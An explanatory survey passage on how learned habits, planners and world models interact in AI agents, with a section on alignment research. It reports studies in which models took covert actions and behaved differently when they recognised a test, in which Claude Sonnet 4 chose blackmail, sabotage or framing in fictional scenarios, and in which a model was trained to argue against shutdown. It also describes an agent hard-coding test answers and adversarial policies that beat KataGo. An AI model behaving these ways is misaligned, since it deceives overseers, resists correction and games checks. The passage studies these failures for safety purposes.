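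The same penalty makes planning for new goals easier, because the planner searches among movements that already work. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, an earlier version of the work, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) tested robots that had learned to use both exits. The robots succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials on each of five goals absent from training, such as seeing as much red as possible. However, habitual behaviour already covered most of what these goals required. Both versions acknowledge that the planner may fail to reach places that habitual behaviour never reaches. The 2024 version gives the example of a player who has to lose deliberately to a weaker opponent.

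### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

KataGo trains much as AlphaZero does, by playing against itself with a tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat it. These opponents don't play Go well in general, but they win because KataGo badly misjudges certain positions. Its many users had apparently not exploited this weakness in the three years since its release.

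Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, investigated whether further training could remove the weakness. They trained new opponents, or adapted old ones, to play against the defended versions. The first row of the table gives the original opponent's result against an undefended version:

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games won by the opponent |
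|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on examples of the weakness | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on further examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| Separate version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move, so these programs searched far more than they needed to beat people. More search helped against most opponents but didn't remove the weakness. Another opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the nine-round version, won 81% of games against that version at 512 simulations per move.

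The defences worked against opponents that the program had already played. In the nine-round experiment, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest opponent at 256 simulations, but then lost to variations that people find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and found the same weakness, which rules out the original network design as the cause.

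Researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only itself rarely reaches positions that its habits avoid, so neither search nor game results can correct its judgement of them. This explanation fits the loop in which habits steer the planner that trains them, but the experiments don't separate it from other possible causes. The defended versions were trained on many examples of the weakness and still failed to learn the general idea, so the way networks generalise may contribute as much as the choice of games.

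### Does the loop converge?

AlphaZero's training resembles *policy iteration*, a classic method that estimates the value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best under those estimates, and repeats. With exact values and a finite set of states and actions, it reaches an optimal policy. In 1996, Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave a bound for the case in which the estimates are off by up to ε. After enough rounds, the policy's loss compared with an optimal one is at most

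2γε / (1 − γ)²

The bound comes from following the loss from one round to the next. If D_k is the most that the policy in round k can lose from any state, then

D_{k+1} ≤ γD_k + 2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each round removes 1% of the old loss and adds at most 1.98. The two amounts balance when the loss is 198, which is the bound. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8 out of a possible 10. Even then, it does not rule out the policy cycling forever among several imperfect ones.

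Practice is usually much better than this. The bound assumes the largest possible error in the most harmful direction, round after round. In reality, errors partly cancel, and many don't affect the choice. If the best action is worth 0.5 more than the next, errors of 0.01 can't change their order. Looking further ahead also helps. For a planner with a correct model that compares every sequence of h actions, the bound becomes

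2γ^h ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)]

With h = 10, it falls from 198 to about 19. Results from real games or tasks also correct the value estimates, but only in states that the agent visits. KataGo's errors are small enough in ordinary games for it to play at a superhuman level, but they can remain very large in positions it seldom reaches.

### A universal agent that predicts its own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues studied whether this kind of loop could match the best planning in a very general setting in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). They compared it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer can run. AIXI considers a huge class of possible environments, typically all computable ones, weights each by its plausibility, and plans by exhaustive search.

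Their alternative, Self-AIXI, keeps the same weighted mixture of environments, ξ, but replaces most of the planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It has a second mixture, ζ, over policies it might be following, and updates this mixture after every action it takes. Given a history h, it chooses

a = argmax over a of Q(h, a; ξ, ζ)

where Q is the expected reward for taking action a now and then acting as ζ predicts. Each choice therefore improves on the predicted habit by one step, and the prediction then learns from that choice.

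This can go wrong in much the same way as a search with a low prior. Suppose the courier earns 4 if she turns right, while turning left takes her to another junction where one road earns 10 and the other nothing. She predicts only a 30% chance that she would take the good road, so turning left seems worth 3 and she goes right. She would in fact choose the good road at the second junction, but she never gets there, so her prediction doesn't improve.

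Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as its history grows, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The mixture of environments includes the true one.
2. The mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy.
3. The agent is *sensible off-policy*. Roughly, its average shortfall from the best policy after the worst action it could take must be less than 1/γ times its shortfall after its own action.

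For γ = 0.99, the ratio in the third condition must be below about 1.01. The courier fails this condition because she loses nothing after turning right, but her predicted choices would lose 7 after turning left. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. They also tested practical approximations of both agents, and Self-AIXI's approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

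The second condition is hard to meet because Self-AIXI's policy depends on a mixture that must already contain that policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI models its own behaviour but still doesn't treat itself as part of the environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), another extension, notes that the agent must still explore enough to learn an accurate world model.

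In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use exploration to remove the third condition, which they consider unjustified. Their version of Self-AIXI acts at random with a small probability τ. The courier would then sometimes turn left, choose the good road and learn from it. Once she predicted a more than 40% chance of choosing the good road, she would prefer to turn left. Their argument implies an eventual shortfall of at most about 2τ / (1 − γ), on a scale where the best possible return is 1. With γ = 0.99 and one random action in 10,000, this bound is about 0.02. The theorem still requires the first two conditions, and it doesn't limit how long the agent may take to reach the bound.

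### Applying the loop to human judgement

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop for training AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. He calls it *iterated distillation and amplification*, and in 2017 he compared it with AlphaGo Zero. A person working with many copies of a model takes the place of the tree search:

1. Train a model to answer questions as the person would.
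2. Give the person a harder question and several copies of the model. The person divides the question, passes the parts to the copies and combines their answers. This is *amplification*.
3. Train a new model to give the team's answer directly. This is *distillation*.
4. Return to step 2 with the new model.

If the person consults 10 copies each time, the first distilled team stands in for 11 people (the person and ten imitations), the next for 111 and the one after that for 1,111. This is meant to make the model far more capable while keeping the person's values. But the loop's only standard is the judgement of the person, who relies more and more on the model's answers. It has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who won a game.

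In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scheme depends on how exact the copies are. He accepted that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. But training produces imperfect imitations, and he saw no reason to assume that a large system built from them would keep the person's good intentions. Small errors could accumulate as one team's answers trained the next. If each of the 1,111 contributions had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 70,000.

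Christiano's replies, one of which is redundancy, don't require perfect copies. If the person asks three copies each time and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 1,111 contributions are right rises to about 72%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The majority vote that Yu and colleagues used to filter a language model's answers has the same weakness.

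Another reply concerns *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to help people notice and correct its mistakes. Christiano argues that a roughly corrigible model would help its overseers make the next one more corrigible, so small deviations would shrink. The overseer in each round is also a team, which should be better at finding faults than the single model it trains. Yudkowsky doubts that corrigibility would survive imperfect copying, or that checking each small step would ensure the safety of the whole.

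A simple equation shows what they disagree about. Let d be the model's deviation from what the person would want, e the new error in each round, and r the fraction of the old deviation that remains:

d_{k+1} = r d_k + e

If r is 0.8 and e is 1, the deviation never exceeds 5. If r is 1, it reaches 100 after 100 rounds, and if r is above 1, it grows exponentially. In policy iteration, the discount factor γ plays the role of r and is below 1 by definition. For human values, the argument that r is below 1 rests on an expectation about how corrigible models would behave.

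Early experiments tested only parts of the proposal. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei applied it to five algorithmic problems, including finding shortest paths. The model learned to solve them without being given correct answers, but a simple program divided up the questions instead of a person. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then combining the summaries. About 5% of its summaries matched the average quality of those written by people. Neither experiment involved many rounds of training on questions of human values.

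Christiano's research has since turned mainly to other approaches, but parts of the loop are now common. Developers often train language models on answers that a model reached by reasoning for longer, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. These checks give the loop an outside standard, as the rules do in Go. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to questions that have no such check.

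## How can one check that a habit still serves the goal, and repair it?

An agent that keeps its planner can use it to audit the habit:

1. Let the habit act as usual, and pick some of its decisions at random, say one in a hundred.
2. Run the planner from the same states, for longer than it ran when it produced the training examples.
3. Use the planner to estimate the value of its own choice a⋆ and of the habit's choice a, and record the loss Q(s, a⋆) − Q(s, a).
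4. Average the losses, and examine the largest ones individually.

If planning takes 2 seconds and the habit takes 0.01, running the planner to check one decision in a hundred raises the average computing time from 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per decision.

The third step matters because counting mismatches can be misleading. A rare but serious mistake can waste more time than a common minor one, as with the courier's wrong turns.

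The audit detects common mistakes, including those in states that only the habit reaches, but it can miss rare ones. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Auditing more often where an uncertainty signal is high can help find them. If the habit guides the planner's search, the planner may also miss the same mistakes as the habit. When the planner has an accurate world model, the auditor can reduce this problem by giving every action a similar prior in the search.

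An auditor who checks single decisions also assumes that the planner would make all the later ones. To measure how much is lost when the habit makes every decision, the auditor has to compare whole runs with and without planning. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, using a version of MuZero trained on recorded Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the agent that produced the recordings scores 100%, the median score was 203.2% for the policy alone and 265.3% with search. The auditor learns the total loss from such a comparison, but not which decisions caused it.

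### Changing the goal in a test environment

An audit under the old goal can't show whether the habit would follow a new one. For that, testers can adapt the revaluation experiments that psychologists run on rats. Harm van Seijen and colleagues designed such a test for learning agents in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), where LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it:

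1. Train the agent from starting points all over an environment with two exits, one worth 4 and the other worth 2.
2. Reduce the first exit's reward to 1. From now on, start every training run in a small zone around that exit, which the agent can't leave for the rest of the run.
3. Pause the learning from time to time and test the agent from starting points everywhere. An agent that has adapted heads for the second exit, except from inside the zone.

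The agent learns about the change in one place and has to apply what it learned everywhere else. Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero failed to do this, and Wan and colleagues found the same for PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other agents with learned world models.

Wan and colleagues also compared three simple agents with world models in a grid. All three learned the first task equally well, but only one adapted when the task changed. One of the others updated its stored values only for the state it was in, so distant states kept their old values. The third predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that it would go on behaving as before. An agent with no world model outscored the two that failed to adapt, because it kept going to the old exit for a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A tester should therefore record where the agent goes as well as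 its score.

The test doesn't show whether a failure comes from the habit, the planner or the world model. To isolate the habit, the tester has to switch the planner off during the tests and measure how much retraining it takes for the old behaviour to disappear. The result also applies only to the kind of change tested, so an agent that adapts to a new reward may still fail to follow a new instruction.

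Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested how language models respond to new instructions. They kept the history and current observation from one point in a recorded task, but replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might select a blue product when the new task asks for a red one. In most settings, the longer they trained a model on recorded tasks, the more often it repeated the old action. Attention to the words of the task also declined overall during training.

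They also replaced the task with "xxxx" and let the models ask what to do. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when recent events suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when they left a choice open.

These tests examine one decision at a time, so they miss drift that builds up over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, had agents work on an intermediate goal for a long period. The longer they did this, the further their stated goals moved from the original one, often towards a mixture of the two. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents maximised profit for 15 steps and then had 10 steps to minimise emissions. How well they switched varied widely between model families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched well when it could reason first. The models' weights didn't change during these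 tests, so the old goal persisted through the agents' record of their own actions.

### How many trials does a guarantee take?

A statistical guarantee puts a limit on how often the habit fails. The tester runs it n times from independently chosen starting points and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more:

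P( true rate − measured rate ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For 99% confidence and a margin of 0.01, the right-hand side has to be 0.01, so

n = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000 trials

This limits how far the true rate can lie above the measured one. To show that the true rate is within 0.01 of the measured one in either direction, the tester replaces ln(100) with ln(200), which gives about 26,500 trials. A margin of 0.001 takes 100 times as many. Fewer trials are enough if the tester decides in advance to accept only a perfect record, because a habit that fails 1% of the time has a 1% chance of getting through 459 trials without a failure.

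Each trial has to be a separate run, because decisions from the same run aren't independent. The result also holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose the courier's habit fails on 0.5% of trips in dry weather and 30% in snow. After 23,000 dry trials, the measured rate would be close to 0.5%, but in a month with snow on half the trips she would fail on about 15%. Testing several habits also weakens the guarantee. If a designer tests ten inadequate habits, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%.

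In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) combined this kind of test with a planner that tolerates copying errors. Their planner controls a simulated chemical reactor by setting a coolant flow between 0 and 2. They tightened the planner's limits so that the reactor would stay safe even if every command were off by up to 0.0051. They then trained a neural network on 1.6 million of the planner's decisions.

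In each trial, the network had to stay within 0.0051 of the planner at every step until the reactor came close to its target, where a simpler controller is safe. It passed 99.87% of 34,980 trials. The two-sided margin of error for that many trials is about 0.87 percentage points, so Hertneck and colleagues could conclude with 99% confidence that the network would pass at least 99% of the time. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner, though the whole procedure took roughly 500 hours of computing.

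A trial fails if the copy strays too far from the planner even once, whether or not the reactor becomes unsafe. The reactor could therefore stay safe more often than the guaranteed rate. But the guarantee depends on the planner's equations describing the reactor correctly.

*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) proposes designing the training to meet the error limit, so that no test is necessary afterwards. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extended this approach to planners whose choices can jump between some neighbouring states. If neither the planner's output nor the network's can change quickly near a training point, a network that is accurate at that point is also accurate close to it:

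error at x ≤ (L_planner + L_network) × distance to the training point + error at that point

Each L is a *Lipschitz constant*, the most that an output can change per unit of change in the state. In a reactor with four concentrations, the constants were 3.15 and 3.5. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.01 at the training points and 0.05 anywhere else. Every state therefore had to lie within 0.04 / 6.65, or about 0.006, of a training point, and this required 6,417,883 points. The trained network was 35 times as fast as the planner, and its largest error in 16,000 test decisions was 0.00086.

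This limit doesn't depend on how often each state occurs. However, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the planner's constant from 10,000 points, and a steeper change somewhere between those points would invalidate the limit. The state and its training point also have to lie in the same smooth region of the planner's behaviour, which spacing the points evenly doesn't ensure. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With four quantities, halving the permitted distance multiplies the number of points by about 16.

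The planner also has to leave a margin for the copy's errors. In a second example, a drone that planned 30 steps ahead, this margin reduced the range of altitudes available at the end of the plan by 31% and the range of velocities by 37%.

One can also check every decision as the agent makes it. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), the network proposes a sequence of commands, and the system tests whether it would stay within the limits. If it wouldn't, the system continues with the last safe sequence and adds a command from a backup controller at the end. Checking one sequence takes much less computation than searching for the best one, and the check also protects the system in states that nobody sampled. Like the other guarantees, this one relies on the world model.

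### Relabelling, deleting and retraining

If the habit has learned outdated answers, the agent can keep the recorded situations and replace the answers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that takes states from earlier games and searches them again with the latest network. These searches provide the policy's target in 80% of training updates.

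Relabelling can greatly improve a habit. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' Atari experiment, a network trained to copy the recorded actions had a median score of 54.0% when acting without search. Training it on fresh searches from the recorded states instead raised this to 203.2%.

MuZero's world model learned its rewards from the old records, so after a change of goal, the designers have to recalculate those rewards and retrain the model before searching again. If the records never include a certain action, the model still can't learn what reward it brings.

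Designers can also repair a neural network's habit by deleting old training examples. Theo-Agent recorded which readings supported each stored belief, so it could delete a belief as soon as one of those readings changed. A neural network has no such record, so its designers have to decide how many old examples to delete. Keeping too many lets them interfere with the new ones, while deleting too many makes the network forget things that are still true.

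Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, addressed this by having each new experience replace the oldest one from a similar state. Suppose the courier's memory holds 10,000 experiences, 400 of them near the market. After 400 new experiences there, she has replaced all the old ones and still has the other 9,600. If she always discarded the oldest experience overall, she might need 10,000 new ones to remove everything outdated. If she gathered them all at the market, she would have no memories of anywhere else.

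With this kind of memory, a neural version of Dyna adapted well to the changed reward in the LoCA test, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 improved substantially. The program learns which states are similar from random movements at the start of training, which may not cover enough of a complicated environment. The method also repairs only the world model's training data, so the agent still has to plan again wherever its old choices depended on the change, and retrain its habit on the results.

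Audits can also supply training examples. When a decision has a large loss, designers can add the planner's answer for it to the earlier examples, as DAgger does. They should run the next audit on fresh decisions, because a habit can do well on the corrected states and still fail on others, as the defended Go programs did.

If the habit ignores its goal, more examples of the same kind may make this worse, as Liu and colleagues found. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded response, they calculated the loss under the correct task and under a similar but different one. Let ρ be the second loss divided by the first. The penalty applies when ρ falls below its value at the start of training:

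penalty = 0.3 × max( 0, log ρ_start − log ρ_now )

For instance, if ρ falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the penalty is 0.067. A low ρ means the model gives the response almost as high a probability under the wrong task, so the penalty encourages it to use the task description. Average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

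### Training on reasons as well as actions

A policy trained only on actions has to infer what they have in common. With language models, developers can also train on the reasons. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes how to do this with a written set of safety rules:

1. Put the relevant rules in the prompt, and have a reasoning model write a chain of thought that refers to them, followed by an answer.
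2. Use a second model, which can also read the rules, to filter out poor responses.
3. Remove the rules from the prompts, and train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score the answers.

The model then has to recall the rules for itself. It still reasons before it answers, whereas Yu and colleagues discarded the reasoning so that their model would answer immediately. OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted attempts to get round its rules better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while answering harmless requests.

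In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the method on *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After training on rules against such actions, o3's rate of covert actions in unfamiliar situations fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. A few serious failures remained. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The real improvement may therefore be smaller than measured.

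Do reasons generalise better than examples of good behaviour? Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two at Anthropic. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so after different kinds of training:

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
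|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The reasoning in these examples appeared in the visible answer because the model's private thinking was turned off. The last row is the strongest evidence of generalisation, because the model had learned to give advice and the test required it to act. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations similar to the test, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

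The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, which could have improved the advice itself as well as the explanation. Without the rewriting, harmful choices rose to 19%.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a simpler behaviour. They trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then gave it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. But with an irrelevant sentence about the question being part of a larger set, it was still 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this result, which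 suggests that some of the benefit of adding reasons may have little to do with their content.

They also deliberately trained a model to argue against being shut down, and found that explicit reasons strengthened this undesirable behaviour. In a larger model, further training on harmless material could erase the safer behaviour learned earlier, while its general abilities remained. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after any later training.

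A model may not act on the reasons it states. Liu and colleagues trained a model on examples that restated the task before each action. In one test, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### When the planner's own goal is wrong

All these methods assume that the planner's goal or the developers' written rules are correct. Suppose the courier's planner counts minutes but ignores damage to parcels. Her habit takes a smooth road, which protects the parcels but is one minute slower than a cobbled street. An audit would record a one-minute loss, and relabelling would teach her to take the cobbled street. The new habit would pass a statistical test once it copied the planner closely enough. A revaluation test would show only whether she responds to changes in the goal as written, and training on reasons would teach her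 why speed matters.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for testing how AI agents behave as well as what they achieve, gives an example from programming. Asked to fix a bug, one agent hard-codes the answers to the test cases, and another corrects the underlying fault. Both pass every test, so if passing is the planner's goal, an audit finds no loss in either, though a programmer who read the code would see the difference.

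Finding such a mistake takes evidence that isn't part of the planner's score. The courier's employer could inspect parcels on arrival, or ask customers to judge a sample of deliveries without seeing the planner's estimates. If the objective is wrong, the employer has to correct it before the planner relabels anything. For language models, Kutasov and colleagues likewise treat making rewards match the developers' principles as a separate problem, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.
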